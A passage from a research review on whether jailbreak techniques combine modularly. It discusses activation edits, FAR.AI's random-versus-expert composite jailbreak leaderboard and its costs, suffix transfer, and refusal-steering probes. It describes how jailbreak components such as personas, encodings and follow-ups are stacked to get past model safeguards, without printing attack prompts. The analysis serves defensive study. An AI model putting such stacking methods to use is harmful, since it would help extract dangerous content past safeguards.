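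The researchers used the same requests to build these edits and to choose the best settings, so the numbers are probably too favorable. The repair's effect on Qwen3 was also inconsistent. On AdvBench, it raised the model's refusals by 99.2 points under one template and by 0.2 points under another.

#### Removing one component's effect

In a second set of edits, the researchers targeted one component at a time, moving the states just before the answer towards their average value in prompts without that component. They tested these edits on 258 AdvBench requests they had set aside, using two of the templates and two layers in each model. The table shows the changes for prompts with the scenario and closing instructions but no persona.

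| Model | Scenario edit: harmful compliance | Scenario edit: benign refusals | Instructions edit: harmful compliance | Instructions edit: benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

All eight edits reduced harmful compliance, which is good evidence that the states just before the answer influence whether the model complies. But the scenario edit in Gemma mostly made the model refuse whatever the request, raising refusals by 87.4 points for benign requests and 74.6 points for harmful ones. Llama's 33.5-point increase in refusals of benign requests is also far too high for a practical defense. The researchers present the edits as a way to study the mechanism, not as a safeguard.

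The effects behind the averages varied widely, even between nearby layers. Under one template, editing Llama's layer 12 lowered harmful compliance by 31 points and raised benign refusals by about 1. The corresponding edit at layer 13 lowered compliance by 91 points and raised benign refusals by 65.5. In Qwen3, the instructions edit reduced compliance by 63.6 points at one layer but increased it by 4.7 points two layers later.

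The edits were usually weaker when the persona was present. With the full prompt, editing the closing instructions out of the model's states changed compliance by +1.6 points in Llama, −10.4 in Gemma and −4.1 in Qwen2.5. Deleting the instructions from the prompt text lowered compliance by an average of 29.7 points in the same three models, though that average covers both benchmarks and all four templates. An edit built from a component's average effect therefore doesn't reliably undo that component across contexts. Defenders trying to subtract a technique from a model's states face the same problem as those trying to predict the effect of a combination from the separate effects of its components.

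#### Narrower edits in Llama

The researchers then looked for smaller parts of Llama that carry the effects, using one template and AdvBench. They focused on attention heads, which move information between tokens. They replaced the outputs of three heads in layer 15 with those heads' outputs on a matching prompt without the scenario. On the 258 reserved requests, this reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points and raised benign refusals by at most 0.4 points. Doing the same with two random groups of heads had almost no effect for one group and increased compliance by 16.3 points for the other.

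This looks like a much better tradeoff, but the low refusal rate on benign requests may be partly built into the method. For a harmful request, the edit copies outputs from a prompt that the model often refuses. For a benign request, it seems to copy them from a prompt that the model would answer anyway, so there is little refusal to copy. A deployed system also wouldn't have a matching prompt with the scenario removed. And a low refusal rate doesn't mean the answers were good. Even before the edit, the judge considered only 14.3% of the answers to benign requests useful when the prompt included both the scenario and the instructions, compared with 53.9% with the scenario alone and 65.1% with the instructions alone.

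The effects of the edits aren't additive either. In a test on 32 requests, replacing one part of layer 10 reduced compliance by 40.6 points, and replacing three heads in layer 12 reduced it by 34.4. Doing both reduced it by 53.1 points, far less than the sum of 75. The researchers suspected that the layer 10 part worked through the heads, but the edit to layer 10 was just as effective when they held the heads' outputs fixed. They identified parts of the network that influence refusal but couldn't say how those parts work together.

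### Larger models and reasoning

Most of the evidence comes from small models, and the full roleplay prompts were less effective on a larger one. Under one template, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 34.2% of the AdvBench requests, up from 2.5% without roleplay. Written reasoning helped Qwen3 much less. With thinking mode on, it still complied with 91.1% of harmful requests on AdvBench and 87.9% on HarmBench under roleplay. In both models, the difference between harmful and benign requests again stayed strong at the request and weakened just before the model began to write. The researchers didn't repeat the eight-way comparison on the 70B model, so it's unknown whether the components interact differently in that more resistant model.

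## Whether recombination finds better prompts

The roleplay experiment didn't mix parts from different templates, so it couldn't test the fourth claim about modularity, that recombination finds better jailbreaks than other kinds of search. Most research on breeding prompts aims to make a model more accurate on harmless tasks.

### Crossing prompts for harmless tasks

A program can cut a string of bits anywhere, but half a sentence is usually useless, so prompt optimizers use a language model for crossover. The model combines two parent prompts into a child. For example, if one prompt for math problems includes an instruction to list the known quantities first, and another includes an instruction to check the units at the end, the child might include both. For mutation, the model rewrites a single prompt. The optimizer then scores the new prompts on practice problems, keeps the best and repeats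 the process.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes two early systems of this kind. EvoPrompt joined segments from two parent prompts and randomly altered some elements. Promptbreeder relied on mutation and could also have the model write new mutation instructions.

Newer systems try to find out which parts are worth exchanging. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026), the program lists the problems on which each prompt did better than the others. A language model then compares the prompts, selects the principles that seem to explain those wins, and edits the best prompt to include them. The selection is needed because a single win may be luck. The "competent" genetic algorithms similarly tried to detect which bits belonged together before moving them.

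A model that has just read where several prompts succeed and fail can write a good instruction that none of them contained. If the child prompt is better than its parents, the improvement may come from an instruction the model added rather than from recombination.

*PromptEvolver* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that the details of the exchange matter little. The system searches for a prompt that makes an image generator reproduce a given picture. Replacing its detailed instructions for starting, crossing and mutating prompts with minimal ones reduced the similarity to the target picture only slightly. In another test, giving the crossover model the images that each parent had produced made very little difference to the score. If crossover worked by picking out each parent's strengths, the images should have helped, unless the model could already predict them well enough from the text.

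Neither comparison removes crossover or includes the random-parent control from the headless chicken test. Researchers could easily run that control here by giving the model one good prompt and one unrelated prompt of similar length, with the same instructions to combine them.

In an ablation in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), removing crossover slowed an automated search for jailbreak prompts, and removing mutation slowed it more. Crossover may have helped by combining good parts of different prompts, or because searches generally benefit from making both large and small changes. Without a control that crosses prompts with random parents, there is little reason to prefer the first explanation.

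### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 composites

In the largest test of combined components, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared composites drawn at random with composites chosen by an expert. The test involved no breeding. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues describe 67 components, each with one of four roles. Most were adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities.

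| Role | Components | What it does | Number in a composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request | One |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the attack, for example with a persona | Any number |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it | At most one |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the first answer | At most one |

These rules allow more than 100 million composites. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, specified another 500. Both pools covered the 23 core strategies about equally, so the expert's advantage must come from the choice of the other components and how they fit together, not from concentrating on the best few strategies.

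#### The three-stage filter

The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests generated by language models, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests with no stated purpose, and half make the harmful purpose plain. Running every composite on every request would have cost too much, so they used a filter.

1. Each composite is tried on eight requests per domain. It continues in a domain if it succeeds on at least four.
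2. The survivors are tried on 24 new requests, and again have to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining composites are tried on all 72 requests. One that succeeds on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The first stage rejects few good jailbreaks, since a composite with a true success rate of 75% would fail it less than 3% of the time. Luck matters more at the end, where a composite with a true rate of 70% has about a one in five chance of succeeding on at least 54 of the 72 requests.

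Three automated graders scored each answer, which counted as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and covered enough of a checklist of harmful content. The researchers compared these grades with human labels on 600 answers, 400 of which came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The graders counted 194 of those 400 as successes, and people disagreed with only 6. But people judged 58 of the 206 supposed failures to be successes, so the published counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

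#### Random and expert choices

The main results cover four companies' flagship models. For each model, a composite counts once if it is universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random composites | Universal among 500 expert composites |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

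Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly an order of magnitude, based on the number of jailbreaks found. But the expert pool was half the size of the random one, so that count understates the advantage per composite. The expert's success rate was 12 times the random rate on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the random ones worked in just one.

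The researchers didn't find any universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, which they tested two weeks earlier. Finding none among 1,000 random composites means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 composites drawn this way would be universal. The result doesn't cover attacks outside the 67 components, and the researchers deliberately left out methods that adapt to the model's answers. Tests on models that never fail also can't show how components combine. When the researchers sent Claude Fable 5 the 360 requests without a jailbreak, the provider's systems blocked every one before the model wrote anything, so some composites may never have reached the model either.

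Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses its own attacks, covers newer models. Its November 2026 results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon show a 5.7% chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. The chemical figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. These figures can't extend FAR.AI's table because they are chances per attempt, while the table reports the share of composites that are universal.

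#### What the rank correlation can show

The researchers ranked the ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a domain by average success rate in each pool. The two rankings were almost the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical order). They conclude that the expert improved attacks on the weak points that random search already finds and didn't uncover different kinds of vulnerability.

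The correlation shows only that domains weak against random composites are also weak against expert ones. Two very different attacks could produce the same ranking of domains if defenses are stricter in some than in others. In biology, for example, no random composite was universal on any model, and Grok's and Gemini's providers blocked most of the plain requests before the model could answer. To learn whether the two pools exploit the same weaknesses, the researchers would have to compare which components succeed, or which individual requests they succeed on.

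#### What a universal jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak in two ways. The simpler method divides the money they spent on random composites by the number of universal jailbreaks, which gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

The other method estimates the cost for an attacker who tries composites in random order, tests each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. It also counts jailbreaks that share most of their components as partly the same discovery. Excluding biology, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok by this method, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. Where the random search found nothing, the estimate is a lower bound of $14,200.

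FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. A jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain to count towards the $58 average, and none was universal in biology.

The statement also compares $58 with more than $14,000, a gap of over a hundredfold, but the two figures come from different methods. If the attacker skips the initial eight-request screen, the cost on Grok rises from $58 to between $719 and $954, while the $14,000 lower bound stays the same, so the gap is at least 15-fold. The models rank the same either way. All the estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

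### Whether small effects can explain the expert's success

A component's marginal lift is the success rate of composites that include it minus the success rate of those that don't. FAR.AI measured it in the random pool, where components vary independently, so it is close to a main effect in a factorial experiment and, like a main effect, can mislead when components interact.

The researchers charted the lifts of ten components. The expert had used five of them far more often than the random search did, and all five had positive lift. The other five, which the expert had never used, had negligible or negative lift. So the expert's favorites weren't popular just because they appeared in prompts that worked for other reasons. But the lifts are small, no more than about 5 percentage points in either direction.

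Some of these lifts are also imprecise. A composite can have at most one of the 17 transforms, so each transform appears in fewer than 60 of the 1,000 random composites. If the success rates of composites have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of a transform's lift is nearly 3 points.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained how small advantages might accumulate, using the example of an expert who picks three techniques that are each 20% more effective than the alternatives. Multiplied together, those gains give a factor of 1.73. That is far short of 12 or 26, but those larger factors are based on the number of composites that pass a threshold, and a modest rise in the average can push many composites over it at once.

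#### Effects that add in percentage points

To test this properly, it helps to know how often a typical random composite succeeded, which we can calculate roughly from the cost estimates. An attacker who tests every composite fully needs 103 requests for each. If the attacker first tries one request and continues only if it succeeds, the average falls to 1 + 102m, where m is the average success rate. In Timm and colleagues' figures for Grok, this trial lowers the median cost across the domains from $925 to $129, about 14% of the original. That makes m about 13%, or 11% after allowing for good jailbreaks that fail the one-request trial by chance. The same calculation for Gemini gives 7% to 11%.

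If random sampling includes each optional component half the time and effects add in percentage points, the average random composite's success rate is halfway between those of the best and worst possible choices of components. Since the worst can't succeed less than 0% of the time, the best can succeed at most about 26% of the time on Grok, twice the average. A component that random sampling rarely includes, such as a particular transform, could contribute more, but no more than its own lift.

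The expert did much better than that. On Grok, 77% of the expert's composites succeeded on at least 75% of requests in some domain, so the composites averaged at least 58% success in their best domains. This comparison is rough because it sets each composite's best domain against a typical one. Still, small lifts that add in percentage points almost certainly can't make three quarters of the composites in a pool universal.

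#### Effects that add in log-odds

The effects of components can fail to add up in percentage points even when the components don't interact, as the earlier log-odds examples showed. In a hypothetical case, the expert always includes five helpful components, while random sampling includes each half the time. Each component adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of success, whichever others are present, and a composite with all five has log-odds of 1.2.

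| Helpful components present | Share of random composites | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 19% | 0.1% or less |
| Two | 31% | 0.8% |
| Three | 31% | 5.7% |
| Four | 16% | 31.0% |
| Five | 3% | 76.9% |

The random composites succeed 9% of the time on average. Only 3% of them pass the 75% threshold, a share between the real figures for Gemini and Grok, while all of the expert's composites pass it. So the expert can have a large advantage without any interaction in log-odds, because the first few components barely raise the success rate against a model that almost always refuses.

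However, each component in this example has a marginal lift of 11 points, more than twice the largest value on FAR.AI's chart. The example could still be consistent with the chart, depending on how the researchers averaged. They say they measured the lifts across the random sweep, which included all four models, but not whether they excluded the two that never failed. Only eight of the 20 model-domain pairs produced any universal jailbreaks in the random search. If the average covers all 20 pairs and the component has no effect in the other 12, an 11-point lift would appear as 4.5 points, which is within the chart's range.

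If the average covers only Grok and Gemini, the same lift would appear as about 9 points, and the real components must be weaker than the imaginary ones. The expert could then have succeeded by choosing well from a larger number of weak components, since the list has 44 besides the core strategies, or the chosen components could reinforce each other. The published lifts are consistent with either explanation.

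Gleave's account suggests that some techniques interact. He told The Cognitive Revolution that most of them fail alone and work when stacked, and that much of the expert's skill is common sense about which ones belong together. Some combinations repeat the same idea, while others join two different strategies. This fits Wei and colleagues' two failure modes, which suggest that components are redundant if they work in the same way. But components can also fail alone and work in a stack without interacting, as in the table above.

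FAR.AI already has the data for a better test. Its researchers could fit a model with one log-odds effect per component to the 1,000 random composites, then use it to predict the results of the 500 expert ones. If the expert's composites consistently beat the predictions, the expert knows something about combinations that the separate effects don't capture. If the predictions are accurate, a defender could estimate the strength of untested composites from a random sample, which would be the most useful form of modularity so far. The researchers would probably have to include some of the expert's strong composites in the fit and predict only the rest, because most random composites fail and give little information about strong ones.

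#### Lifts across domains and models

Timm and colleagues also charted the lifts of six components separately for each domain on Grok and Gemini. Three raised the success rate on both models in every domain shown, while the other three had mixed results. The researchers picked these six to illustrate the contrast, so the chart doesn't show what share of the 67 components is dependable. The mixed results may also be partly noise, because each domain on each model has much less data than the whole sweep.

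The expert hadn't tailored the composites to any particular model or domain, yet the same 500 did very well on both Grok and Gemini. This suggests that an expert's general sense of what works is very useful, though the composites reflect only one person's judgment. The researchers expect that tailoring would have found still more.

The experiment does not settle the fourth claim, because neither pool came from recombining successful jailbreaks. A fair test would start from the 63 universal jailbreaks that random search found on Grok and give three programs the same budget. One would exchange components between these jailbreaks, another would change one component at a time, and the third would cross them with random composites. The evidence so far shows that informed choice beats random combination by a wide margin, but not that crossover beats a good simple search.

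### Limits on stacking

Adding more useful components may raise the odds of success, but the target model still has to understand the prompt. FAR.AI allowed only one transform per composite because chains of transforms tend to produce prompts that the target can't read. The lifts therefore don't measure the effect of combining two transforms.

Adding components can also waste space on parts that don't help. Random composites included many components that the expert left out, some with negative lift, so part of the expert's advantage comes from leaving components out.

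#### Whether jailbroken answers get worse

A jailbreak might also get an answer but make it less accurate, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Souly and colleagues found this loss in GPT-4o. Gleave described a more extreme case to The Cognitive Revolution, from work by Kristina Nikolić, Florian Tramèr and others at ETH Zurich. They trained models to refuse math questions, which are harmless and have known answers, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%.

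A more recent study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), found that the loss shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models made by Anthropic, their employer, using multiple-choice science questions from five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost on average 33.1% of its normal accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 percentage points.

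The two studies are compatible because the 92% is a worst case, the 7.7% is an average, and they concern different models and jailbreaks. The trend within Zhu and colleagues' study is more informative than the comparison between studies, because the researchers applied the same jailbreaks to weaker and stronger models. They took the best result from ten ways of posing each question, so their figures apply to an attacker who is willing to experiment.

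Larger models did better mostly because they were better at reading disguised text. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced the stronger models' performance relatively little, with losses mostly in single digits from Sonnet 4 onwards. So for a strong model, the performance lost to stacking seems to depend heavily on which components are stacked, with transforms such as ciphers causing the larger losses.

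Longer jailbreaks reduced accuracy more. The number of tokens a jailbreak added had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the share of accuracy lost, and the relationship held separately for jailbreaks with ciphers (0.59) and without (0.72, though only nine jailbreaks had none). This is some evidence that each added component reduces accuracy further. But length is a crude measure of the number of components, since a single elaborate encoding can add more tokens than several short instructions. Adding components to the same jailbreak one at a time would test the effect directly.

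The loss was also greater on questions that take more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needs the least, which mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Tests with single questions may therefore underestimate how much a complicated composite would impair longer work.

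FAR.AI's graders checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not that they were correct, so some of its universal jailbreaks may have produced answers that were convincing but wrong. That is unlikely to explain the difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on poor answers as a safeguard for their most capable models, and the falling loss supports this advice.

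## Whether jailbreaks and their components carry over between models

The fifth claim about modularity is that components transfer between models. This is harder to test than it sounds, because a whole prompt, a component's effect, and the interaction between two components can each transfer without the others.

A whole prompt transfers if the same text works on a second model. This shows that the two models share a weakness, but not that the prompt has separable parts. For example, a string of meaningless characters can transfer even though it can't be divided into techniques. A component transfers if adding it raises the success rate on both models. A defender could then test components on an open model and expect those that raise the success rate there to do the same on a closed model. An interaction transfers if two components help or hinder each other to the same degree on both models.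 A defender needs interactions to transfer in order to predict how well combinations will work on one model from tests on another.

Suppose two components each raise the success rate from 0% to 10% on both of two models, but using them together raises it to 40% on one model and only 5% on the other. The components transfer between the models, but their interaction doesn't. The choice of scale can also make an interaction seem to differ between models when it doesn't, as the earlier log-odds example showed, so researchers who compare interactions between models have to account for how often each model complies with the plain request.

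There is little evidence on whether jailbreak components and their interactions carry over between models. Three of the six components that FAR.AI charted by domain helped on both Grok and Gemini. In the pairing study, no pair of components showed a gain on all three target models. Researchers have studied the transfer of whole prompts much more.

### The dispute over optimized suffixes

Andy Zou and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that a computer search could find short, mostly meaningless strings that jailbreak a model when appended to a request. Many of these suffixes also worked on models the search had never used. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), originally titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy tried such suffixes on 13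 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, since a suffix can work on several other models and still fail on most. Researchers have since mostly studied what predicts transfer.

### What predicts whether a prompt transfers

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on each of four small or older open models. They then tried each suffix on the 99 questions it wasn't made for, giving 990,000 suffix-question pairs per model.

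Their main measure uses a refusal direction, v, which is the model's average state for harmful requests minus its average state for harmless ones, taken at the last token. If a is the state for a question alone and a′ is the state for the question with a suffix, then

push = a · v − a′ · v.

A large push means the suffix moved the state a long way from refusal. The researchers also measured how closely the plain question lined up with the refusal direction, and how far the suffix moved the state at right angles to that direction. The table shows how much the log-odds of success changed when each measure rose by one standard deviation.

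| Measure | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | +3.05 | +3.45 | +3.61 | +1.06 |
| Question's alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Sideways shift | +0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | +0.53 |

When a suffix's push on the model's state was one standard deviation stronger, the odds of success were multiplied by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama-3.2. Similarity in meaning between the original question and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Whether a suffix carries over therefore seems to depend on its effect on the model's state, and depends little on how closely the new question resembles the original.

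However, the push is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. The researchers measured it on the target model with the suffix in place, just before the answer begins, which is close to measuring the refusal itself.

In a transfer test between two of the models, suffixes made on Llama-3.2, the more resistant one, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. Push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to tell. If this asymmetry is general, a jailbreak found on a well-defended model is more likely to work on other models than one found on a weakly defended model.

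#### Similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict transfer without running the jailbreak on the target model. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. They measured a prompt's strength on the source model by its average score across the ten answers. The prompt counted as successful on the target model if the best of its ten answers scored above 0.5.

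To measure how similar two models are, the researchers took 10,000 harmless instructions and, in each model, linked every instruction to the 100 others whose states were closest to its own. They then divided the number of links found in both models by the number found in either. If two models share 50 of the 100 links for every instruction, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

In the most similar pairs of models, a prompt's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other fairly well. Transfer varied more among less similar pairs and was strong in some of them. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there are only six such models, which make 15 pairs. Four of those pairs come from the same family, and models in the same family usually share training data and safety training as well as representations.

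Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change the similarity directly. They trained three "student" models to imitate a "teacher" from another family on 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in each student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The students never saw the teacher's answers to harmful requests. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which is like sharing about 59 neighbors out of 100 instead of 44. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher.

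This is better evidence than a correlation, but the training also changes which prompts count as strong on the student. If the training makes the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful prompts will still count as strong, and those would do better on any target. Training the same student on a third model's answers would show whether transfer depends on resemblance to the teacher.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent requests, not only gaps in safety training. The two explanations are compatible, because models that represent requests similarly may well end up with the same gaps after similar safety training. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a base model's internal states predict with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks carry over to models fine-tuned from it.

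Angell and colleagues warn that lenient judges can also make transfer look more common than it is. If two models respond to a confusing prompt with harmless text, such a judge counts the prompt as a jailbreak that transfers.

#### Some techniques transfer better than others

The final version of the same study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. The researchers suggest that natural language exploits representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. But 14 of the 20 models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a small model may be unable to read a cipher. Since stronger models decode disguised text better, ciphers might transfer more reliably among them.

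Other published figures give a rough idea of whether the same techniques work best on different models. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) lists success rates for 13 jailbreaks on four older models. The comparison here excludes two of them, one because its suffixes were made separately for each model and the other because it often led a model merely to repeat the question. For the remaining eleven, success rates on Vicuna-13B have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those on Vicuna-7B and on Qwen1.5-14B, but only 0.1 with those on MPT-7B. Eleven jailbreaks are too few for precise correlations, and these were selected for being effective. Still, a defender who had ranked them by success on Vicuna-13B could have predicted much of their order on Qwen1.5-14B but very little of it on MPT-7B.

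Kirch and colleagues ran 35 jailbreak methods on five newer small models and found that four different methods were the most successful on at least one model. The best method's success rate ranged from 14% on one model to over 90% on another. Some components could still transfer between models, but a defender can't assume the strongest technique on one model will be the strongest on the next.

#### Changes to internal states don't travel

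Two models can respond to the same text in the same way but represent it differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this for a simple pair of networks, then tests attacks that change a language model's internal states directly instead of its prompt. These attacks jailbroke the model they were made for but failed on others. The later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, proposes that such attacks transfer only when the two models' internal geometries align. Researchers therefore usually have to examine the internals of one model at a time to learn whether different jailbreaks work through the same mechanism.

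### One correction for many jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested whether a correction built from one type of jailbreak would stop others. The method has four steps.

1. Take a harmful request with and without a jailbreak, record the model's state at the end of each prompt in a middle layer, and subtract the plain version from the jailbroken one.
2. Average this difference over 282 requests. The result is a jailbreak vector, which represents how that type of jailbreak shifts the model's state.
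3. Choose 20 successful examples of each type, none of them used to build that type's vector. Run them again while subtracting one type's vector from the state at every token.
4. Count how many still succeed, and repeat the test with a random vector of the same length.

The vectors for different jailbreak types pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. The researchers also made a version of each vector without its harmfulness component, the part that lies along the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over the vectors.

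| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT-7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

A vector made from almost any one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, including those that look nothing like that type. Even the vector made from meaningless suffixes worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary language. The random vector stopped 20% to 43% of the jailbreaks, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model, but the real vectors did far better. The Llama-2 result is less informative because it rests on only 37 jailbreaks and two vectors.

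Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery conclude that diverse jailbreaks share a mechanism, a large part of which is reducing the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Removing the harmfulness component made the corrections much weaker on every model in the table except MPT-7B. However, the jailbreaks that reduced the signal most weren't the most successful. One that worked on more than 95% of requests on Qwen reduced it comparatively little.

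The experiment is also ambiguous in a more basic way, because subtracting a successful jailbreak's vector might stop any jailbreak, however it worked. The model usually refuses the plain request and answers the jailbroken one, so every such vector contains the difference between refusing and answering, and subtracting it pushes the model back towards refusal. The corrections also damaged the models. Qwen, on which they were most effective, lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on a standard knowledge test, compared with up to 5 points for the Llama models and 2.8 for the others.

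### Predicting success on an unseen method

Kirch and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by training probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to predict which jailbreaks would succeed.

1. Run 10,800 jailbreak attempts on a model, and have an automated judge label each as a success or a failure.
2. Record the state at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything, and average it over the layers.
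3. Train a probe to predict success from this state, on data with equal numbers of successes and failures. A linear probe adds up the numbers in the state with a fixed weight for each. Nonlinear probes can also respond to combinations of numbers.
4. Test the probe on new prompts from the same methods.
5. Train it again without one of the ten most successful methods, and test it on that method.

On familiar methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. On unfamiliar methods, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% for four models, depending on the model and the kind of probe, but was 74% to 79% for Ministral-8B. The researchers infer that different methods exploit different features of the model's state.

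This result has two other possible explanations. First, because the methods had very different success rates, a probe could do well on familiar methods just by recognizing which one was used. That would not help it predict whether a new method would succeed, even if every method worked through the same mechanism.

The other problem is that accuracy depends on the cutoff between predicted successes and predicted failures. Suppose a new method succeeds on 30 of 300 requests, and the probe gives those 30 the highest scores but puts all 300 above the cutoff. The probe ranks the prompts perfectly, but its accuracy is 10%. A ranking measure like the one Angell and colleagues used would have distinguished this error from a real absence of shared features.

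#### Steering with the probes

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' states while the models responded to 100 plain harmful requests. Without changes, the five models complied with 21.0% of requests on average. Moving the states towards what the probe associated with failed jailbreaks lowered compliance to 15.2% with a linear probe and 4.8% with the best nonlinear one. Moving them in the opposite direction raised compliance to 27.8% and 41.0%, respectively.

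The larger effect of the nonlinear probe suggests that a single linear direction misses part of what matters. But a probe trained on jailbreak attempts still controlled whether the models refused test requests that contained no jailbreak, so the probes had apparently learned something general about refusal along with whatever was specific to each method. The researchers say that universal features may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

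### Whether the two findings conflict

The measurements are compatible, though the conclusions seem to clash. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested whether a single change to a model's activations can undo many jailbreaks. Kirch and colleagues tested whether a probe that predicts success for some jailbreaks also predicts it for others. If many different features feed into one decision to refuse, changing the activations near that decision will stop every jailbreak, but a probe that has learned only a few of the features will miss jailbreaks that use the others.

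Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this kind of structure in ordinary refusals. They computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for help with crimes, questions too vague to answer and tasks the model can't perform. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 to the model's state had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

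These cosines are close to those between the jailbreak vectors, though one paper treats them as a sign of similarity and the other as a sign of difference. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, which is consistent with both a shared part and a distinct one. Joad and colleagues then broke the states down into many narrower features and found a common core that was active across categories, plus a long tail of specialized features. When they removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests, a difference that had not shown up when they added directions.

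This makes the success of the jailbreak vectors weaker evidence for a common mechanism, because quite different directions can all produce refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that a signal can identify harmful requests accurately and still cause refusals of benign ones when it is added to a model. In a small Qwen model under attack, adding a harmfulness direction raised refusals of harmful requests to between 71% and 83% at the best settings, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of benign requests. When the researchers only read the same kind of signal to detect attacks, they caught every harmful prompt with no false alarms.

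#### Harmfulness and refusal

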